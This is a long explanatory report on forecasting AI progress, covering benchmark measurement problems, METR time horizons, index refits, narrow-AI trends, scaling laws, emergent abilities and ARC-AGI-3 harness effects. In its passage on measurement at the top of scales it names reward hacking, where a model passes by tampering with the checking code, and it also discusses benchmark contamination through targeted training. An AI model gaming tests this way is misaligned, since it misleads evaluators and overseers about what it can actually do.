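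The cause is a shortage of long tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate its 50% horizon. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest, leaving few failures to set an upper limit on the estimate. Joel Becker of METR, who recalled the estimate as 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to about 8 or 20 hours. At a doubling every four months, going from 8 to 20 hours would take more than five months.

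On a chart by Globaia, the frontier time horizon had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but Globaia notes METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Unlike the score on a saturated benchmark, METR's horizon estimate can keep rising beyond the length of the longest tasks, but it then depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on observed failures.

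Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee expects METR would also struggle to recruit experienced programmers for several weeks of work, since many would have to leave their jobs to do it.

Faulty questions and cheating also distort results near the top of a scale. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% legitimately. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee notes that differences within such a narrow range could be random. In a single-author preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) lists corrections, contamination and reward hacking among the events that have affected METR's suite, ARC-AGI, SWE-bench,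 MMLU and other benchmarks. Reward hacking means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the code that checks the answer.

Evaluators have to decide how to count such attempts, and their choice can change a model's horizon. Suppose a model passes six out of ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, two of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluators discard the two attempts. Based on these tasks alone, its 50% horizon would be more than eight hours, less than eight hours or exactly eight hours, respectively. A model that cheats more often than its predecessor could thus appear much more capable or less capable because of the scoring rule.

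### When the scale itself changes

A slope is meaningful only if the first and last readings are on the same scale. Readings on the ECI may not be, because old scores can shift whenever Epoch AI refits the index. Ho and colleagues describe one cause. Few models do well on the hardest new benchmarks, so most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks. As stronger models are tested, the difficulty estimates change, and so do the capability estimates that depend on them.

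The fixed points of the scale can amplify such changes. Suppose that a refit reduces the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5% before Epoch AI converts the results to the public scale. That gap must still equal 20 points, so the conversion stretches all other gaps by about 5%. A model 24 points above GPT-5 would gain 1.3 points even if it had answered no new questions. The stretch would not change the ratio of two slopes within the same edition.

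Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in the September table but 154.0 in Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 acceleration. The next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, scores 2.0 points higher than Gemini in the September table. An analyst who compared GPT-5.2 Pro's September score with Gemini's score from the acceleration analysis would find a gain of only 1.1 points and conclude that progress had been about half as fast.

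The discrepancy is larger for GPT-4. Globaia's chart, which uses Epoch AI's data as of November 2026, puts the frontier at 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and at 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. In Epoch AI's September table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version scores 121.9. Globaia may have plotted the June version at the March date, or a later refit may have lowered the March version's score. The 4-point difference is more than a typical quarter's progress.

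The danger is greatest for the latest comparison, which interests forecasters most. The September table puts the frontier at 162.5 in June 2026. Subtracting that from Globaia's November figure gives a gain of 11.5 points in about five months, nearly twice the usual pace. But Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry lists a November 4 report on moving the index to a Bayesian model, so the two figures may come from different methods. To measure the gain, an analyst has to take both scores from the same edition.

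METR's scale has also changed, and Costa tried to measure by how much. He took seven models that METR had tested on both its original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, and its successor, Time Horizon 1.1, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their old and new horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the rate of growth unchanged.

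The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old suite therefore differed by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A trend that doubled every five months on the old suite would double roughly every 4.1 months on the new one, with no change in the models. Combining old results for early models with new results for recent ones could therefore make growth appear to accelerate when it had not.

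Seven models are weak evidence for this correction. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size had a 63% chance of detecting a departure as large as the one he found. Small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, so the true slope may be closer to 1. But his method ignores errors in the old horizons, which usually makes a fitted slope too shallow. He estimates that detecting a 10% departure reliably would take about 31 models tested on both suites, if they were as noisy and as spread out as the seven.

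Most of the measurements in Costa's audit also come from METR. He collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, and counted 71 substantive measurements, of which 52, or 73%, were METR time horizons. That share probably overstates the concentration, because METR derives two horizons for each system, 50% and 80%, from the same fitted curve. METR's data cover 26 of his systems, so these pairs would account for all 52 measurements. Counting one horizon per system would reduce METR's share to 26 out of 45, or 58%. Costa chose the systems himself and describes the collection as an audit sample, not a census, so neither percentage applies to AI evaluation as a whole.

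All the horizons depend on the same tasks and scoring procedure, which limits how far one measurement can confirm another. A flaw in either can affect many models at once. Outsiders also have little data for checking what caused a fast quarter. Only seven of Costa's 62 systems have both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used in training, and none of the closed models released in 2026 has such an estimate.

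## Why does progress in narrow AI look smooth?

Narrow AI has much longer performance records than general-purpose AI because its tasks stay the same. Many of these records show steady improvement from decade to decade but are often much less regular over a single year.

### Chess ratings and speech errors

The Swedish Chess Computer Association played chess programs against each other and published their Elo ratings until 2023. From 1984 to 2020, the top rating rose by an average of 54 points a year. A program rated 54 points above its opponent should score about 58% in a match, counting a draw as half a win.

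| Year | Top program | Rating | Average yearly gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | – |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2138 | 85 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | 47 |
| 2010 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3227 | 62 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 35 |

The yearly figures are more uneven. The top rating gained nothing in 1986, 134 points in 1999 and 13 points in 2000. The curve did not visibly change as machines reached and passed human ability. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine rating passed the best human rating in 2006 and kept rising for years.

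The largest yearly gain came in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 raised the top rating by 303 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* equates this jump to four years of progress at the earlier rate, and finds no jump equal to ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Faster computers account for part of the 2008 gain. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) notes that the association introduced new hardware at the same time, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points.

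The top rating then stood still for five years and was 3241 in 2013. Ignoring the jump and extending the old trend from 2007 gives 3259 for that year, only 18 points too high. Adding 54 points a year to the 2008 rating gives a figure 267 points too high. The top programs ran on the same type of computer from 2008 to 2016, which probably explains part of the standstill, since Grace attributes roughly half of all chess progress to hardware. A later test, *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attributes 30–50% of the progress to computing power, but it covered only fast games.

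Newer ratings cannot extend the Swedish series. The testing site Stefan Pohl Computer Chess rated the best version of Stockfish at 3914 in November 2026, but the site uses its own scale, which is not linked to human ratings.

Speech recognition is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives this rate for Switchboard, a collection of phone calls between strangers. It was 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015, although these figures come from different evaluations. The rate fell by about 15% a year until 2000 and by about 6% a year after that.

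Saon and colleagues extrapolated from the historical trend and expected machines to reach human accuracy, then estimated at an error rate of about 4%, within a decade. A year later, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system had reached human accuracy. Its target was easier than 4%, because the team had tested professional transcribers and found an error rate of 5.9%. Other researchers used a more careful process and got 5.1%, and Microsoft reached that figure too in 2017.

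The best published word error rate on Switchboard had fallen only to 4.3% by 2022. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected the reference transcripts and the scoring rules, which reduced the error rate for the same system's output to 2.3%, so about half of the recorded errors had been due to flaws in the test.

The test was also narrow. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data. The 2015 IBM system's error rate was 8.0% on Switchboard but 14.1% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family. Grace warns that progress on well-defined measures tends to overstate progress on what people care about, such as how many situations a speech recogniser works in.

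### Scaling laws

Prediction error in language models can follow a still smoother curve. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its error on each token, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, a probability of 20% gives 1.6, and certainty gives 0. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text and relate it to the computing power used in training, or compute:

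L = L∞ + aC^(−α)

Here L is the average loss, C is the compute, and a and α are constants fitted to the data. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term, aC^(−α), is the reducible error.

If α is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. If L∞ is 1.70 and the reducible error starts at 1.00, three successive tenfold increases lower the total loss from 2.70 to 2.59, 2.49 and then 2.41. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times the compute.

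The formula doesn't include time, so it produces a smooth trend over time only if compute grows steadily. If compute triples every year, the reducible error in this example falls by about 5% a year, or 1.4% a quarter. If spending stalls, progress stalls too, even though the formula still holds.

Researchers at OpenAI made scaling laws well known in 2020. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that developers who followed the 2020 advice were building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. With the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text did better. A fitted curve therefore describes one way of training, and a better method can shift it. Sarma and colleagues still count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that have predictive value.

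### What makes a curve smooth

These curves have a fixed objective, so every improvement counts towards the same number. The measures are also continuous, or close to it, so they register small improvements that a pass-or-fail test could miss. A slightly better prediction, for example, lowers the loss slightly. The inputs have usually grown steadily as well, and the pause in chess after 2008 suggests that progress can stall when one of them stops growing.

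Averaging removes much of the remaining unevenness. Grace looked at programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The programs' overall performance in competitions improved by 5–15% a year, but the gains on individual problems varied widely. In a separate set of results, chosen to illustrate fast progress, one problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Another was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1998 and took 2.9 seconds in 2001.

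Progress looks smoother when it is the sum of more independent gains. If each gain typically varies by as much as its average size, the sum of 100 gains varies by about 10%, and the sum of four varies by about 50%. A decade of computer chess contains many more improvements than a year does, which helps explain why the trend line looks straighter over the longer period.

General-purpose systems meet these conditions only in part. Pretraining loss meets them as long as developers keep the data and method much the same. General capability has no fixed objective, because benchmark designers replace tests that models have saturated. The ECI averages over many benchmarks, which dampens a sudden gain on any one, but its frontier advances only when a model sets a new record, about twice a quarter. Total compute may also grow steadily while companies change how they use it, as they did when they expanded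 reinforcement learning.

### From prediction error to task scores

A smooth fall in loss does not guarantee a smooth rise in task scores, partly because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.5. The probability it gives to the right answer rises from 5% to 61%, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.0025, so the improvement in arithmetic would be easy to miss.

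*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data to test whether the pretraining loss of smaller models predicts how well larger ones do on specific tasks. The results closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. The other 61% may still be predictable, since a score can follow a regular curve that isn't a line. But a forecaster with results only from small models may not know which curve to use.

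*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that some abilities appear suddenly with scale, while other scores get worse, or fall before they rise. Choosing a better measure removes only some of this irregularity. More encouragingly, the review cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have about the same capability, even when their size and design differ. This helps a laboratory compare its own experiments, but it helps less with the public frontier, where competing models learn from different data.

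More flexible methods can predict task scores better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from the training histories of openly available models. It predicts a model's later accuracy from the model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks its mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. These small errors are consistent with the 39% figure, because a curve of the wrong shape can still come within a few points of the right score. However, the average error can be low even when the predictions for a few tasks are far off.

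### Does reinforcement learning follow a predictable curve?

After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to improve models on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The usual measure is the pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) therefore fits an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (Cₘ/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, B sets the curve's steepness, and Cₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The researchers get more stable fits by leaving out about the first 1,500 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of training. They measure the pass rate on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve does not show whether the skill carries over to other kinds of work.

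The ceiling is hard to estimate early. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve usually levels off only at compute far beyond most researchers' budgets. Several teams therefore use a straight line, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The curve and the line both fit the observed data very well, with an average R² above 0.99.

A good fit over a small range of compute does not guarantee good predictions beyond it. In a hypothetical example, an S-curve has a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and a B of 1, so it passes through 50% at Cₘ. At twice that compute, the S-curve and a straight line with the same slope at Cₘ (plotted against log compute) both predict 60%. At ten times the compute, the S-curve predicts 75% and the line 85%, and at 100 times, the S-curve predicts 79% and the line an impossible 119%.

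*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and average scores, but varied more for programming and planning, where training was noisier. If compute tripled every year, it would double in two to three quarters. That would be a useful range for a quarterly forecast, but only if the laboratory kept the same model and training method.

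### AlexNet and AlphaGo

New methods have also broken trends within narrow AI. In ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, and no team got below 25% in 2011. The neural network AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012. The better of two human annotators had an error rate of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

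The size of AlexNet's jump depends on how the error rate is plotted. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress at the earlier pace using the plain error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. Only two earlier contests define the trend, so nobody can tell which scale makes it a straight line.

The record for the board game Go is longer. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is an extra piece that a weaker player places at the start. Progress was still uneven. In one series of matches against young human players, the handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point did not change for three years.

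DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat top professionals. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that its first version was not far from the trend, at four to five stones above the programs of four years earlier. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, was well ahead of the trend, at first by about six years, then by about ten after he converted stones into Elo points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI progress to be more abrupt, suspected that stones had been picked in hindsight to make the advance look predictable. Grace's report used stones in 2013, before AlphaGo existed, but Christiano's two estimates show that the size of the lead depends on the measure.

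Christiano attributed the fast progress to how little money had previously been spent on Go. Grace's survey supports this, since individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the programs. If he is right, the old trend reflected a small and stable effort, and it ended when a large company joined in. This helps explain the jump, but an analyst could not have predicted it from the ratings without also knowing how much DeepMind was about to spend.

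## Why do some abilities appear suddenly?

General-purpose systems also improve suddenly on single tests, and each possible cause leaves different evidence. The scoring rule may make gradual improvement look sudden. A new training method may make a task possible for the first time. Testers may give a model a better harness or more computing power to use while it works on an answer. A laboratory may also start training for a task it had neglected.

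### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step must succeed, and the steps fail independently. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 95% |

From the first row to the last, reliability per step rises by about 10 percentage points, while the success rate on the task rises by almost 95. An evaluator who gave each model 20 attempts would probably see no successes at a reliability of 0.90, one or two at 0.95, and about 12 at 0.99.

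If the scoring rule caused the leap, a score for each step should rise gradually, and the older models should occasionally complete the whole task. In 1,000 attempts, the model in the first row would complete it about five times and the model in the second row about 77 times. A forecaster who measured that 15-fold increase would have some warning before the task looked solved.

The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done, since a program that fails at step 40 of a 50-step bank transfer has not transferred the money. Real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so their success rates may be higher than the formula implies.

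### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues plotted the accuracy of language models against their scale. On some tasks, small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. They defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", as quoted in *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). If such abilities are common, researchers can't predict from tests on small models which abilities larger ones will have, including dangerous ones.

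Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from the scoring. An arithmetic test that requires the exact answer gives no credit for a result with one wrong digit, so it works like the 50-step task. When they replotted the results with continuous measures such as the loss, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

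A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), reduces the mechanism to two lines. A hidden score z grows slowly with the model's scale s:

z = a log s + b

The test records a success only if z is above a threshold τ, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at τ even though z is continuous.

Other critics doubted that the abilities were new. Larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and instruction tuning makes them better at following directions. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the argument that these two improvements explain the apparent emergence. If so, performance should jump less when testers remove the examples from the prompt or use models without instruction tuning.

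Later work found thresholds that remain even when researchers change how they measure ability. Du and colleagues compared ability with pretraining loss instead of model size, which earlier researchers had used. They concluded that some abilities appear once the loss falls to a tipping point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". A laboratory can predict its loss fairly well, so it could also predict such an ability if it knew the tipping point, but it usually learns this only after a model has passed it.

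Chance can also affect whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. Training starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models that learned addition from different seeds and were then tested on longer sums than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. Depending on the seed, the curve of performance against size could look smooth or show a sudden jump.

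Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The chance rises steadily, but a company that trains one model of each size may well see two failures followed by a success. Training many models of each size would reveal the steady rise, but this is too expensive for frontier models.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study covers five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten models, each trained with a different random seed. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned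 it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

The researchers also tracked a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. It stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Several attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words affect its next prediction, changed at the same point. They had drawn on all the earlier words about equally, but now they concentrated on the relevant ones. When the researchers copied the new patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the rise, that version gained most of the ability.

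In an artificial task, each of 16 output digits depended on three of the input digits. The model learned the 16 rules in separate sudden steps, in an order that varied with the random seed. When the researchers steered the model's attention to the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost at once, so the difficulty lay in finding which digits mattered.

These experiments show that some leaps are real, at least in small models on simple tasks. The leaps occurred within single training runs, so the experiments don't show that a leap between two released frontier models has the same cause. In October 2026 the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented sudden abilities as one of the most interesting results of scaling, but reported that their suddenness was contested. The 2023 criticism seems right about many of the original examples, and the later work refutes only the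 broader claim that every leap is an artefact. It is still unclear how often real thresholds matter at the frontier.

### New training methods

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives a few example pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A program using brute-force search won the first major contest, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. Variants of that approach dominated for the next three years. In 2024, a method called test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from each puzzle's examples during the test, reached 53.5%.

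Late that year, OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, did very well on these puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating as a result. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also by ARC Prize, reports that in March 2026 even the newest language models still did poorly on these puzzles if they did not reason before answering. Years of growth in size and data had not been enough, which suggests that reasoning before answering caused the jump.

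A laboratory can test whether a new training method caused a sudden gain by training the same starting model with and without it. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. A powerful method should raise scores on many tasks at once, and competing laboratories should make similar gains after they adopt it.

### Harnesses and inference budgets

ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor, consists of small turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of ten human testers had solved completely.

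In July 2026 OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised old messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score rose from 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness to 38.3% with OpenAI's, while the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but other companies' models respond in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from the chip maker Nvidia.

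ARC Prize says it uses a plain harness because it treats every company's model alike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Specialised harnesses can also contain human insight into particular games. With a harness built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Evaluators can separate the harness's effect from the model's by running the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one. Harness results can also give early warning of what models may later do without the harness. In May 2026, while official scores were still in the low single digits, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a self-reported score of 63.1% on the easier public games. *ARC-AGI-3* expects the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models themselves. It cites the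 precedent of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

### Neglected tasks

A laboratory can also make a test easy for its models by training them on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method in which a model generates new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the laboratory trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, until most of those in the real test resemble something in the training.

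ARC Prize believes this has happened with its first two tests, either deliberately or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model's reasoning still used the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI puzzles, but weaker evidence that Google set out to beat the test.

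A gain from targeted training should be narrow, so it should shrink on new tasks that differ from all the public ones. ARC Prize therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public games.

Investment affects the order in which abilities arrive. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that automation will spread first to fields where companies can collect the necessary knowledge, check answers exactly and earn a return. A task outside those fields may remain unsolved because nobody has worked on it, and a company can change that by deciding to work on it.

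### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

The best score on ARC Prize's standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The test conditions changed slightly along the way. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new standard prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the prompt probably explains little of the later rise.

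The scoring rule explains more of the suddenness. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides a human player's number of moves by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many moves gets 25%. Later levels also count for more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 in a five-level game. A model that completes the first two levels in twice as many moves as the human scores 20% × 25%, or 5%. A model that completes all five in the same number of moves as the human scores 100%. The second model's score is 20 times as high, although it completed only two and a half times as many levels and used half as many moves per level.

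ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* points out that models did not approach human efficiency gradually. Once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it generally needs about as few moves as a person. This looks like a real threshold in learning a game's rules, which the scoring magnifies.

On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model. That test used the Provider Adapter, a harness with OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long records. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the adapter, so the change of harness alone raised the score by about 36 points.

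The inference budget mattered mainly when the harness was poor. On the standard harness, raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. The maximum run on the standard harness also cost less than the low one, at about $26,000 compared with about $38,000.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the fair one is 62.7% against 7.8%. Fully separating the effect of the model from that of the harness would also require GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the private games with the adapter, because its 38.3% in OpenAI's harness comes from the easier public games.

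The scores don't show whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, which suggests the gain was narrow. But Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the tie is weak evidence.

Other laboratories soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. These models may have used harnesses like the adapter, since the score listed for GPT-6 is the one it got with the adapter. Even so, the test went from nearly impossible to saturated in about eight months.

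### FrontierMath Tier 4 from July 2025 to September 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 Astra reached 97.6%, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

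The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If errors had made 42% of the Tier 4 problems impossible to score correctly, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old set. A model that scored 5% would have risen only to about 9% with those problems removed. Errors in the test could therefore have lowered high scores a great deal, but they cannot explain why the first models failed.

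We also can't tell from two scores 14 months apart whether the climb was sudden. OpenAI's launch page listed Claude Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra, at 83% on FrontierMath, after earlier versions of the page had given 87.8% and 78%. A rival model was therefore already close to Astra's score, so Astra itself added much less than the full rise. Mathematics also suits training with automatic checks, and laboratories had strong reasons to work on it. The rise on FrontierMath may reflect fast, well-funded progress rather than a sudden jump, whereas most of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 took place within eight weeks.

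### How a smooth average can hide jumps

The ECI frontier rose by 15 points between the end of June 2025 and the end of June 2026, and by no more than 5.1 points in any quarter. At 15 points a year, it would rise about 7.5 points in six months, the length of the ARC-AGI-3 rise, and about 17.5 points in 14 months, the length of the FrontierMath rise. Growth after June 2026 may have been faster.

Scores on a single benchmark follow an S-curve, so steady progress produces a steep rise in the middle, but this explains only part of the difference. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, going from 20% to 80% took about 13 ECI points. At that slope, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would take about 27 points and a rise from 5% to 97.6% about 31, or around two years each at the usual pace. These figures are rough because scores near 0% or 100% depend on a handful of problems, but ARC-AGI-3 scores rose more than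 three times as fast as this calculation implies, and FrontierMath scores almost twice as fast.

A broad index dilutes such leaps. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, and in a plain average of that many, a 62-point rise on one adds only 1.6 points. The ECI is a fitted score, not a plain average, but one surprising result among many has a limited effect on it too.

An index can rise smoothly even if every one of its parts jumps. Imagine an index that measures what percentage of 1,000 tasks the best model can do. Each task goes from impossible to reliable within a single quarter. The model can do 500 of them now, and each of the others independently has a 10% chance of becoming possible next quarter. The index will rise by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A forecaster could predict the index closely and still give any particular unsolved task only a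 10% chance of becoming possible that quarter.

The index rises steadily only if the tasks jump at different times. If a new training method made 200 of them possible at once, the index would jump by 20 points. The steady rise of the ECI up to June 2026 therefore suggests that recent jumps on individual tests have mostly happened separately, or in groups too small to show in the index.

Knowing what the tasks involve should allow a better estimate than a flat 10%, but human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on games that members of the public could finish, even though OpenAI says it had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after learning to win, but Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels. Scores on related tests can also mislead. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5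 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%, though a difference in harness may explain some of that gap.

AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) observed that future models will predictably be better, but that nobody can say precisely how much better they will be at a given task. A hospital that wants to know when AI can check prescriptions reliably will learn little from the ECI. It would learn more by scoring each step of that job separately and repeating the test with each new model, using the best harness available.

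## Has the pace of progress changed since 2024?

The pace of progress may have changed twice. The first change dates from 2024, when AI companies introduced reasoning models, and appears in public test results from several companies. The second dates from late 2025, and most of the evidence for it comes from inside Anthropic. The case for the 2024 change is much stronger, at least in mathematics and programming.

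### Growth rates before and after 2024

The ECI frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. If growth sped up by the factor of 1.95 that Ho and colleagues found, the frontier was rising by a little under 8 points a year before then.

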